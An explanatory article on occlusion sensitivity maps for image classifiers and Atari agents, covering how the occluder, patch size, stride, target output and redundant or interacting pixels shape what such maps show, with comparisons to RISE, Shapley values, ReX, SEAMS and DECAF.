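# Occlusion sensitivity maps: how the occluder and the number of causal pixels affect what they show

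## What an occlusion map measures and where the method comes from

An occlusion sensitivity map is an image that shows how much the output of a model, usually a neural network, depends on each region of its input. Making one involves covering a small patch of the input, running the model again, recording how much the output changes, and repeating this with the patch in other positions. The map shows each change at the position of the patch that produced it. Occlusion is a perturbation method, meaning that it alters an input and attributes the change in output to the altered part. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) points out that such methods need only forward passes (runs of the model from input to output), whereas gradient-based methods need access to the model's parameters.

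Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, then at New York University, introduced the method for image classifiers in 2013. In *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021) say that research on perturbation-based explanations began with that work. By 2021, other groups had applied the idea to video, text, software code and reinforcement learning agents.

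### The experiments of Zeiler and Fergus

A classifier that labels a photograph "car wheel" may be responding to the wheel or to the road and bodywork that usually surround it. Its accuracy doesn't show which when wheels and cars appear together. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked more generally whether a model locates the object or just uses the surrounding context.

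Their network has eight layers and was trained on the ImageNet 2012 training set, which contains 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning each slides small learned filters across the output of the layer below. The responses of one filter over the whole picture make up a feature map, and layer 5 has 256 such maps. The last layer is a softmax, which turns the raw class scores (the logits) into probabilities that sum to one.

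Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over three test pictures. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activity in the layer-5 feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. They also projected that feature map's activity back onto the pixels to see which part of the picture had excited it.

The first picture shows a Pomeranian and a ball. The strongest feature map responds to the dog's face, and the probability of "Pomeranian" drops significantly when the square covers the face. The top label remains "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it becomes "tennis ball" when the square covers the face and leaves the ball visible.

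In the second picture, whose correct label is "car wheel", the strongest feature map responds to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class falls most when the square covers the wheel. The third picture contains several objects, including an Afghan hound, which is the labelled class. The strongest feature map responds to the faces, but the classifier is sensitive to the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, not only the strongest. The predicted label is also much less stable in this picture. In the 2014 published version of their paper, the key to its label map lists ten classes, including "mortarboard", "ice lolly" and "neck brace", compared with four for each of the other two pictures.

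The second and third pictures show that the part of an image that most excites a unit inside a model can differ from the part the model's answer depends on. Only measuring the output can identify the part the answer depends on.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model localises objects and does not rely on broad scene context alone. The three pictures illustrate that conclusion, but they are weak evidence for a general claim about the network and even weaker evidence that the method is reliable. Zeiler and Fergus gave neither the size of the square nor the distance between its positions, and they did not score the maps against a known answer. Ivanovs and colleagues list the evaluation as "qualitative analysis" in their table of perturbation methods. No known answer was available, because nobody had independent knowledge of which pixels the network used to recognise the hound. Maier, Bayer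 and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, describe this as a general problem with explanations for deep networks, which can be plausible, confident and wrong with no way to tell. The only cross-check in the 2013 experiment was on the feature maps, where activity fell strongly when the square covered the region that the projection had picked out. This result supports the projections but does not establish whether the probability maps are right.

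A second occlusion experiment in the 2013 paper measured changes in the network's internal features and did not produce a map. Zeiler and Fergus took five pictures of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each (the left eye, the right eye or the nose). For every picture, they subtracted the masked picture's feature vector from the original's and kept only the signs of the differences. They then counted how many signs disagreed between each pair of dogs. A low count means that hiding, say, the left eye changes the features in a similar direction from dog to dog, as one would expect if the network implicitly represented left eyes.

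| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the eyes score clearly below random parts. The nose also scores lower, but its margin overlaps with theirs, and at layer 7 the differences nearly disappear. Zeiler and Fergus claimed only "some degree of correspondence", and the 2014 version of their paper omits the experiment.

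### Target output, occluder, patch size and stride

Four choices define an occlusion map. The target output is the number whose change the map records. The occluder, or fill, is whatever replaces the covered pixels. The patch size is the side of the covered square, and the stride is the distance the square moves between measurements. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) describe the usual procedure as moving the square from left to right and top to bottom with a fixed stride. Their software lets the user set the patch size and stride separately for width and height. It also lets the user choose the fill, because they found that its colour affects the result.

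With f for the target output, x for the input and p for a position of the patch, the value of the map at p is

M(p) = f(x) − f(x with patch p replaced by the occluder).

A positive value means that covering the patch lowered the output. Not all published maps follow this convention. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability that remained after covering, so low values mark the important regions in their figures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, calls the second term a "single-reference value", meaning the model's output when some features keep their values and the rest take the values of one fixed reference input. The occluder supplies that reference, so the values in a map are always relative to the occluder used.

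An occlusion map also depends on which model output is measured. Zeiler and Fergus recorded a probability, while Sarpong and Commey take the logit of the target class as the standard quantity for classifiers. Softmax divides the exponential of one class's logit by the sum of the exponentials for all classes, so the probability of "Pomeranian" can fall either because its own logit falls or because the logit for "tennis ball" rises. A map of probabilities mixes these two effects, while a map of the "Pomeranian" logit shows only the first.

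For example, suppose a model takes a greyscale image of 4 × 4 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and outputs the brightness of the top-left pixel multiplied by that of the bottom-right pixel, so the other fourteen pixels have no influence. In this image, the top-left pixel is at 1 and the bottom-right pixel is at 0.2, so the output is 0.2. A patch size of 2 and a stride of 2 give four patch positions, one for each quarter of the image.

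With a black occluder, covering either the top-left or the bottom-right quarter lowers the output from 0.2 to 0, which the map records as 0.2. Covering either of the other quarters changes nothing, so the map marks the top-left and bottom-right quarters as equally important. With a white occluder, covering the top-left quarter changes nothing because its one influential pixel was already white, while covering the bottom-right quarter raises the output to 1, which the map records as −0.8. The map no longer shows the influence of the top-left pixel, although the model and the image are unchanged.

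### Causal set and causal density

To judge whether a map is right, one needs a statement of what it ought to show that does not come from the map itself. The causal set serves that purpose. It contains every input element i for which some allowed replacement value changes the output by more than a threshold:

C = { i : |f(x with element i set to v) − f(x)| > τ for at least one allowed value v }.

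An element is normally one pixel, and the tester fixes the threshold τ and the allowed values in advance. The quantity inside the bars has a precedent in *Neural Network Attributions* (2019), which treats perturbation methods as special cases of the individual causal effect. This effect is the output after setting one input to a chosen value, minus the original output.

The causal density is the number of elements in the causal set divided by the number of input elements. The term is not standard in the literature on these maps.

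In the toy example, let every brightness from 0 to 1 be allowed and let the threshold be 0.1. Darkening the top-left pixel can change the output by 0.2, and brightening the bottom-right pixel can change it by 0.8. Both belong to the causal set, and the causal density is 2/16, or 0.125. None of this is a property of the image alone:

- With a threshold of 0.5, only the bottom-right pixel remains and the density halves.
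- If white is the only allowed replacement, the top-left pixel again drops out, even at the lower threshold.
- If both pixels start out black, no change to a single pixel lifts the output above 0, and the causal set is empty.
- If the model adds the two brightnesses where it used to multiply them, both pixels belong to the set again, even when they start out black.

A causal set therefore belongs to one model, in one state, under stated replacement values and a stated threshold. A claim about "the causal pixels" of a picture is incomplete without all four. The same is true of a claim about the map. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* explains that, because deep networks are non-linear, the results of perturbation methods in general hold for "the exact subset and modification" of the input tested and do not extend to all other perturbations.

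The word "causal" also has a narrow meaning in this definition, covering only a pixel's effect on the model's output. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods yield associations relative to a reference, and that a causal reading requires assumptions about how the data arose. The causal set does not need those assumptions, because the tester sets the pixel and runs the model to measure the effect. The set does not show whether dogs' faces cause anything in the world that produced the photographs.

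A map and a causal set can disagree even when both are correct by their own definitions, because a patch changes many pixels at once and the causal set considers them one at a time. In the toy example with the black occluder, the map gives the same value to all eight pixels of the two marked quarters, although six of them have no influence. A map can also miss pixels that do have influence. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) notes that this may happen when a network relies on a combination of pixels too far apart for one patch to cover. Suppose the toy model outputs the value of the brighter of its two pixels, and both are white. Covering either one with black leaves the output at 1, so the map is blank, although the two pixels together determine the output. The causal set for black replacements is also empty, so the error comes from testing one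 patch or pixel at a time. Testing every combination of pixels would avoid it, but even sixteen pixels have 65,536 subsets, and Ivanovs and colleagues call this combinatorial explosion the main challenge for attribution methods.

*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* raises another difficulty, which applies to both single pixels and patches. Covering part of an image with grey produces an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the images the model was trained on, and the model's response to it may be arbitrary. A drop in the output can then reflect the unfamiliar grey area as well as the loss of what it covers. This matters for a map's faithfulness, which is how well it agrees with what drives the model's output, as opposed to what looks plausible to a person.

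### Atari agents

Much of the later evidence on occlusion maps comes from agents that play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. An agent here is a program that repeatedly receives an image of the game, chooses a joystick action and receives a reward when the score rises. The screen is 210 pixels high and 160 wide. According to *Environments*, the Farama Foundation's current documentation of the standard software for these games, there are 18 possible actions, from doing nothing to moving diagonally while firing, and most games use only some of them.

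The network usually receives a processed version of the screen that a human player sees. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, converted each frame to grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 × 84 pixels and stacked the last four processed frames into one input. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, and as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, several frames let the network infer the movement. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses this 84 × 84 × 4 input and notes that shrinking can blur away small bright objects. In the game Venture the player is little more than a dot, and the remedy was to keep the brightest pixel of each 2 × 2 block before resizing. This matters when covering pixels because the network acts on the processed stack, where an object of a few screen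 pixels may be only a faint smudge.

The output commonly takes one of two forms. The network of Mnih and colleagues returns an action value for each of the 4 to 18 actions available, depending on the game. An action value estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent normally picks the action with the highest value. The agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) instead return a probability for each action and a single estimate of how good the present situation is. They receive one 80 × 80 frame at a time and carry information forward in a recurrent memory, so their state includes that memory as well as the visible frame. Any of these numbers can be the target output, and a map for the value of "left" may not resemble a map for the value of "fire".

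Causal density depends on how one counts the input. A stack of four 84 × 84 frames has 7,056 positions but 28,224 separate values. If an agent's choice depended only on a ball that fills 2 × 2 pixels in each frame, 16 of those values would matter, a causal density of about 0.06 per cent. Finding them by the definition would mean trying each of the 255 other grey levels for every value, which would take about 7.2 million runs of the network for a single stack.

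## How to compute a map, step by step

Computing an occlusion map for one stack of Atari frames takes a few hundred to a few thousand runs, far fewer than computing the causal set, because the map tries only one replacement at each patch position.

1. Fix the target output, for example the score of one class or the value of one action. If the target is the action the agent prefers on the unaltered input, keep to that action in all later runs, even when a patch changes the preference.
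2. Run the model on the unaltered input x and store f(x).
3. Place the patch in the top-left corner and replace the pixels under it with the occluder.
4. Run the model again and store the difference M(p), the original output minus the new one.
5. Restore the covered pixels, move the patch by one stride, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the patch has visited every position.
6. Turn the patch scores into pixel scores.

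Only the patch may change between runs. Dropout layers, which turn off units at random, must be disabled because they would add noise to every difference in output. An agent with a recurrent memory must start each run with the same memory contents. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, accepts extra inputs such as these and passes the same values to every run.

Storing the model's complete output at each occluder position avoids further runs when mapping other target outputs. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (Thoma, 2017) describes Zeiler and Fergus's probability map and label map as products of the same procedure.

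### The number of runs

For an input of H × W pixels, a patch of side k and a stride of s, the number of patch positions is

(⌊(H − k)/s⌋ + 1) × (⌊(W − k)/s⌋ + 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each position costs one run, and the unaltered input adds one more. For an 84 × 84 input the formula gives these counts, with a last row for software that rounds up:

| Patch | Stride | Positions per side | Runs with a patch | Pixels never covered |
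|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 84 | 7,056 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 | 1 | 80 | 6,400 | 0 |
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 21 | 441 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 16 | 256 | 656 |
| 5 × 5, rounding up | 5 | 17 | 289 | 0 |

On an 84 × 84 input, 5 × 5 patches at stride 5 leave a margin uncovered. Sixteen patches side by side span 80 pixels, so they never cover the last four columns or the last four rows, which make up 9.3 per cent of the input. Filling this margin with zeros in the plot makes it look irrelevant, although it was never tested.

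Software differs on this point. The occlusion code of MindSpore, a machine-learning framework, rounds down, while Captum rounds up and cuts off the last patch at the edge. Captum's method covers the margin, but the cut patches hide only 20 or 16 pixels instead of 25. A stride larger than the patch leaves gaps all over the image. The documentation of xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow* warns of this, and Captum does not accept such a stride.

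Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which describes a chest X-ray classifier that scores image patches separately, similarly reports that the running time for its own maps grows with (S/o)², where S is the side length of the image and o is the offset between neighbouring measurements. Processing many altered copies in one batch shortens the wait but does not change the amount of computation.

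Patch size, by contrast, hardly changes the amount of computation at stride 1, so it should be chosen for what the patch hides. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, notes that a large mask may remove several features at once, while a small one can amplify noise and make the estimates unstable. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off for recordings of brain activity. Its windows cover 50 time steps of one channel and advance by 25 steps, and this overlap made the transitions between neighbouring windows less abrupt.

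People often adjust the patch until the map looks reasonable, but looking reasonable is not evidence that the map matches the model's reasoning. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) made this objection in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* and chose their settings by a numerical score. They considered only settings that produced a map within three seconds.

### Which number to record

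Users of a classifier see its probabilities, but a probability hardly changes when the model is nearly certain. Suppose a two-class classifier gives logits of 10 and 0, so the first class has a probability of 0.99995. If a patch lowers the first logit to 5, the probability is still 0.993. A probability map records a change of less than 0.007 for that patch, while a logit map records a change of 5.

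Logits have the opposite problem. If a patch lowers both logits by 5, the logit map again records 5, even though the probabilities and the decision do not change. Recording the difference between the two logits avoids both problems, because the difference changes by 5 for the patch that favours one class and by 0 for the patch that lowers both logits equally.

This problem is worse with action values. Huber and colleagues point out that an action value combines how good the current state is with how good the action is in that state. Suppose an agent values "left" at 50 and "right" at 48. Covering one patch lowers both values by 10, and covering another changes them to 49 and 51. A map for the value of "left" gives the patches scores of 10 and 1, although only covering the second changes what the agent does. A map of "left" minus "right" gives them scores of 0 and 4.

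The action value therefore helps explain why the agent expects a high or low return, and the difference helps explain why it chose one action over another. To study the choice between actions, Huber and colleagues use the advantage, which is the action value minus the value of the state. Many networks output action values but no separate state value. For these networks, subtracting the runner-up's value is a practical substitute, but the resulting map only helps explain the choice between those two actions.

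### Signed or absolute change

A signed map separates regions that support the output from regions that work against it. In the Pomeranian photograph of Zeiler and Fergus, the dog's face would presumably support "Pomeranian" and the ball would compete with it. An absolute map would show both as important without distinguishing them, which matches the definition of the causal set because that definition ignores direction.

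The safest approach is to store signed differences and take absolute values at the end, if at all, because the order matters. If two overlapping patches score +0.3 and −0.3, averaging first gives their shared pixels a value of 0, while taking absolute values first gives them 0.3. Rescaling for display can also remove the sign. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) shifts its maps until no value is negative and then makes them sum to one. After this shift, a pixel with no effect can have a positive value.

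### One frame or the whole stack

When an Atari network receives four frames at once, the experimenter also has to choose how many frames the patch covers. Captum lets the user set the patch's size in every dimension of the input, so a 4 × 5 × 5 patch hides the same square in all four frames and a 1 × 5 × 5 patch hides it in only one. At stride 1, the single-frame patch needs 25,600 runs, four times as many as the four-frame patch.

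Covering the same square in all frames gives one score per screen position, which is easy to read, and removes a stationary object completely. But a fast ball is in a different place in each frame, so the square may hide it in one frame and leave it visible in the other three. Covering a single frame shows whether the newest image matters more than the older ones. However, it also makes an object vanish and return, which may never have appeared in training. The network may also be able to infer the hidden position from the other frames, in which case the score is low even though the position matters.

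### From patch scores to pixel scores

With 4 × 4 patches at stride 4, each pixel lies under exactly one patch and takes that patch's score. When patches overlap, the simplest rule is to put each score at the centre of its patch. For a 5 × 5 patch at stride 1, this gives an 80 × 80 map with no score for the outer two pixels on each side. With a longer stride, the scores form a coarse grid. MONAI, a framework for medical imaging, enlarges this grid to the size of the image without taking any more measurements.

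The alternative is to give each pixel the average score of all patches that cover it:

A(i) = (1/nᵢ) × Σ M(p), summed over the nᵢ patches p that contain pixel i.

Captum and MindSpore use this rule, as does *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* with a 5 × 5 window at stride 1. Every pixel then has a score, but a corner pixel's score depends on one measurement and an interior pixel's on 25. Similarly, *MedicalPatchNet* averages shifted maps to make patch scores look less blocky.

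An additive model shows exactly what each rule does. Let the output be a constant plus a separate contribution gᵢ(xᵢ) from each pixel, and let v be the fill. The true effect of covering pixel i alone is eᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(v), and the score of a patch is

M(p) = Σ eᵢ, summed over the pixels i in p.

The map is therefore the true effect blurred by the patch. If a single pixel has an effect of 1 and all others have none, centre placement produces a 5 × 5 square of ones, in which the causal pixel at the centre scores no higher than the other 24. Averaging blurs the effect a second time, producing a 9 × 9 square whose values fall from 1 at the causal pixel to 0.04 at the corners. Averaging thus marks more than three times as many pixels, but only the causal pixel has the highest value. This affects any score based on ranking when few pixels matter.

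Nearby effects of opposite sign can cancel as well as blur. If a pixel with an effect of +1 is directly to the left of one with an effect of −1, every 5 × 5 patch that hides both scores 0. With centre placement, the map shows +1 two pixels to the left of the positive pixel and −1 two pixels to the right of the negative one, while both causal pixels score 0. Averaging gives the causal pixels +0.2 and −0.2, which have the right signs, but the four non-causal pixels on each side in the same row get the same value as the nearest causal pixel.

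A 1 × 1 patch would remove the smearing in an additive model with almost no extra computation. But a trained network's output may barely change when one pixel is occluded, and then the map shows little or nothing.

### Substitutes and partners

Smearing is a loss of resolution. A different error arises when the effect of one region depends on another, and no occluder can prevent it. Suppose two regions have brightness a = 1 and b = 1, and the occluder sets a region's brightness to 0, a value the model handles well. The table compares three models.

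| Output | Score of a | Score of b | Effect of covering both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum is the earlier example of the two white pixels, where either pixel alone is enough to keep the output unchanged, so the map is blank. With the minimum, occluding either region removes the whole output, so the scores add up to twice the effect of occluding both together. The separate scores add up to the joint effect only in the additive model.

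Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as an estimate of a Shapley value from a single coalition. A Shapley value is a region's average contribution over all the sets of other regions that might be visible with it, and occlusion looks only at the case where all the others are visible. They say the estimate is unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. But independence isn't enough to make occlusion an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value. Regions a and b can vary independently, and occlusion still gives 0 for the maximum of a and b, where the Shapley value is 0.5.

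A photograph can contain several sets of pixels that are each enough for the network to classify it correctly. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows a bus whose rear tyre alone is enough for the network to classify the image as a bus. The front tyre and a sliver of the rear one are also enough. In a picture of a starfish, the paper identifies four separate regions that are each sufficient. A patch that hides one of the four may leave the classification unchanged.

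Redundancy may also explain some poor scores for occlusion on large images. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) scored maps of 45 microscope slides of tissue by AUROC, the chance that a map ranks a random relevant patch above a random irrelevant one. Occlusion scored 0.625, and a random map scored 0.509. The paper's own search method scored 0.324 higher than occlusion and did better on every slide. A diseased slide can contain many patches with tumour, so hiding one would change the model's output little, but the scores don't show that this is the cause.

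### Covering many regions together

The direct remedy is to cover regions in pairs. The 441 patches of the 4 × 4 grid form 97,020 pairs, and the 6,400 overlapping patches form about 20.5 million. Covering pairs reveals the redundancy in max(a, b) but not in the starfish, where all four regions would have to be covered at once. Testing every set of four from 441 patches takes about 1.55 billion runs.

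RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) samples these combinations by hiding random parts of the image many times. It gives each pixel the average output over the masks that leave it visible. Suppose each region is visible half the time. For max(a, b), the output averages 1 when a is visible and 0.75 when an irrelevant third region is visible. For min(a, b), the averages are 0.5 and 0.25. In both models, a and b each score 0.25 above the irrelevant region, so the method works for both substitutes and partners. However, random sampling adds error. With 256 masks, the irrelevant region's score for max(a, b) typically varies by about 0.04. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) reports 49 runs per image for occlusion and 256 for RISE in one set of experiments.

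Shapley values divide the joint effect among the regions, and the shares always sum to the total. In the maximum model, a adds 1 if it appears before b and 0 if it appears after, which averages to 0.5. In the minimum model, it adds 0 if it appears first and 1 if second, which also averages to 0.5. Because the values are the same for all three models in the table, they don't show whether the regions are substitutes, partners or independent contributors. An exact calculation also needs the output for every subset of regions, and for 441 regions the number of subsets has 133 digits.

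Sampling makes Shapley values practical to compute, but the results are mixed. Lei You divided ImageNet pictures into 16 patches and compared each method's ranking of the patches with the effect of deleting them one at a time. KernelSHAP, a sampling method, had the highest rank correlation in the test, at 0.447. He notes that it had an advantage because it queried the model with the same kind of deletion used to produce the reference ranking. Chockler and colleagues ran KernelSHAP at its default settings and found it among the weakest methods in their comparison. The two set-ups differ too much for one result to refute the other.

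### Searching for a smallest sufficient set

Another approach is to find which pixels are enough to keep the model's answer when everything else is hidden. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this sufficiency with sensitivity, which is how strongly the output reacts to a small change. If a model keeps its answer whenever its output is 1, the maximum model has two smallest sufficient sets, one containing only a and the other only b. The minimum model has one, containing both. These sets therefore distinguish the two models, even though their Shapley values are the same.

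Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a set of pixels that preserves the predicted class while a masking value replaces all other pixels, and that has no smaller subset able to do the same. They prove that finding such sets exactly is intractable. Their program, ReX, approximates the search in five steps:

1. Cut the image into four rectangles at random and run the model on their combinations. There are 15 non-empty ones, and the full image needs no new run.
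2. Give each rectangle a degree of responsibility, based on the combinations that keep the original class.
3. Cut the responsible rectangles into four again, and continue until a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces are equally responsible. If two rectangles are needed together, keep one intact while refining the other.
4. Repeat from other random cuts, 20 times by default, and average the results into a ranking of pixels.
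5. Reveal pixels in that order on a masked image until the original class returns.

Their article gives the degree of responsibility in two forms. The formal definition is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel. The algorithm uses 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the class. The two values can differ: for the maximum model, a region gets 1 from the definition and 1/2 from the algorithm, and for the minimum model these values are swapped. Both are above zero for every region that matters here, as the search requires, but the numbers in a ReX map are not exact degrees of responsibility under the formal definition.

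The number of runs is at most on the order of 2ˢ × n × N, where s is the number of pieces per cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting cuts. For an 84 × 84 input at the default settings, this is about 2.3 million, but early stopping keeps the actual number far lower. On the same hardware, ReX took about 4 seconds to rank the pixels of a photograph and 6 seconds including the final extraction, while RISE took about 10 seconds for its map alone.

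For a comparison, Chockler and colleagues took the ranking from each method and measured how much of the image they had to reveal before the original class returned. These are the average percentages on ImageNet photographs for three networks:

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
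| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

Grad-CAM uses gradients from inside the network, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for random combinations of image segments. ReX needed the least area on all three networks, but the test favours it because ReX searches for small areas. On the insertion metric, which measures how quickly the output recovers as pixels return in ranked order, LIME beat ReX on all four data sets with the ViT network. The comparison does not include a plain occlusion map, so it does not show how much ReX improves on one.

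SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, replaces trial combinations with gradient descent. It gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 and builds a composite picture. Pixels with a weight of 1 stay as they are, and a mixture of a strongly distorted copy and a blurred copy of the same picture replaces the rest. The search then adjusts the weights to minimise

(average squared change in the target output) + λ × (budget for visible pixels),

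where λ sets how strongly to prefer a small visible area. The method needs gradients, so it gives up the advantage of occlusion that forward runs suffice.

To test the method, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent of pixels and filled in the rest with estimates meant to look natural to the network. On one vision transformer, the probability of the target class averaged 74.2 per cent, compared with 56.4 for the best competing method. The search took 6,000 model calls and about 49 seconds per image. In a separate comparison of budgets, a shorter search with 600 calls took 4.9 seconds and scored 79.6 per cent, while the long search scored 73.1. They attribute this to the sparser masks that longer searches produce, which rank fewer pixels and so do worse when the test keeps a fixed 10 per cent.

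Whether a set of pixels is sufficient still depends on what fills the rest of the image, a limit that Trędowicz and colleagues state for their own masks. An image can also have several sufficient sets. For max(a, b), a search can correctly return only a, but it would be a mistake to infer that the unmarked region b is irrelevant. ReX keeps a ranking of the whole image so that users can extract further explanations, which is how Chockler and colleagues found the four explanations in the starfish image.

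### Following the response as the picture appears

Lei You's method, DECAF, also compares the model's output with and without one patch, but it examines what the size of the difference hides. Starting from the same uninformative image, it reveals the original picture and the version without the patch in stages. At each stage it records the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions. The difference at the last stage is the ordinary occlusion score. If that score is above a threshold, earlier differences with the same sign as the score count as "evidence" and those with the opposite sign count as "contradiction". If it is below the threshold, all earlier differences count as "fragility". The three parts sum to the average absolute difference.

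He tested the labels with 72 classifiers on pictures in which only the background changed. In 96.4 per cent of 8,289 comparisons between cases with nearly equal total response, the largest of the three parts matched a behaviour he had measured separately, compared with 35.0 per cent for the total response alone. However, the results depend on the stages used. Revealing the picture region by region, rather than fading it in gradually, raised the total response by nearly 80 per cent and more than quadrupled fragility, but barely changed evidence.

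DECAF does not correct for redundancy. Suppose the model's output is max(a, b). If the picture fades in from black, region b is as bright in the version without a as in the original, so the two outputs are equal at every stage and all three parts are 0. If the picture appears region by region and a comes before b, the difference between the outputs is 1 until b appears. DECAF counts this difference as fragility because the final score is 0. Fragility can therefore come from a substitute region or from an artefact of the half-revealed pictures, and You himself warns that fragility does not identify its cause.

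You's count of 18 runs for nine stages covers only a single pair of pictures. A map of 441 patches would take about 4,000 runs, even if the stages of the original picture were reused for every patch. How much the extra runs help depends on the test. On ImageNet, where the test deleted the same patches that the method had removed, the absolute occlusion score had a rank correlation of 0.371 with the right answer, and nine-stage DECAF had 0.379. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures where the test replaced body parts in a different way from the method, the correlations were 0.324 and 0.406.

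## Choosing what to cover the pixels with

A linear model, the additive case in which each pixel contributes its brightness xᵢ times a fixed weight wᵢ, shows exactly how the fill affects an occlusion map. If the occluder gives pixel i the brightness bᵢ, the score of a patch P is

M(P) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), summed over the pixels i in P.

Covering a pixel that already has the fill's brightness changes nothing, so the pixel gets no credit, however large its weight. An empty area gets credit if its brightness differs from the fill's and the weights there do not cancel out.

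Suppose the output is the total brightness of the right half of the screen, so the weights are 1 on the right and 0 on the left. The screen is black except for a white 2 × 2 pixel ball in the right half, and the patch is 4 × 4 pixels.

| Fill | Patch over the ball | Empty patch, right half | Empty patch, left half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | −4 | −8 | 0 |

With a black fill, only the ball has a nonzero score. The grey fill removes 2 units of brightness from the ball's four pixels but adds 6 to the twelve black pixels around it. The ball then has a smaller absolute score than the empty space beside it, so a map of absolute scores shows it as a dim spot on a bright background.

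Covering a dark object with black causes the opposite problem. Suppose the screen is white, the object is a black square of 4 × 4 pixels, and the output is the negative of the total brightness, so it rises as the screen gets darker. A black patch exactly over the object changes nothing and scores 0. Over an empty area, the same patch adds a second black object and scores −16. A white patch scores 16 over the object and 0 over empty areas.

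The grey map of the ball still describes the model correctly. Brightening an empty pixel in the right half changes the output, so that pixel belongs to the causal set if grey is an allowed replacement. But the grey map mixes the effect of removing the ball with the effect of adding a grey square. Measuring only the removal requires a fill that matches what would be there without the object, which is easy to choose on a plain black screen but hard in a photograph.

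### When the occluder acts as evidence

In a nonlinear model, the occluder can also change how the model responds to the rest of the picture. Let x′ be the picture with the occluder and x° the same picture as it would look without the hidden object. Then

f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − f(x°)] − [f(x′) − f(x°)].

The first bracket is the effect of removing the object, and the second is the effect of inserting the occluder. An occlusion map records only the difference between them. For example, if a model outputs the brightness of the brightest pixel, removing a white ball from a black screen lowers the output by 1. A grey occluder raises it by 0.5, so the map records 0.5. Here x° is a black screen. For most photographs x° does not exist, so the two effects cannot be separated.

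The occluder itself can have a large effect on the prediction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. When they removed half of each image at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. They call this distortion missingness bias.

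The distortion also affected the explanations. When LIME was run on the same network with eight fill colours, its top-ranked regions agreed barely more than those of random explanations across all 28 pairs of colours. But LIME hides many regions at once, so a map made by covering one small patch at a time should be less affected.

Missingness bias can also push a prediction towards a plausible class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour remains visible. If covering a single patch of healthy tissue also lowers the tumour score, an occlusion map will mark that patch as evidence for the tumour.

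They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random covering:

bias = Σ q(c) × ln(q(c)/p(c)), summed over the classes c,

where p(c) is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class c and q(c) is the share after covering. If the model labels half of the intact scans "healthy" and 90 per cent of the covered ones, the bias is about 0.37. If the shares do not change, it is 0. A value of 0 does not clear the occluder, however, because equal numbers of images may have switched in each direction.

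### What each fill removes, leaves and adds

| Fill | Removes | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Anything brighter than black | Black objects | A dark square with sharp edges |
| Grey | Detail and contrast | Objects of the same grey | A visible square on a black or white background |
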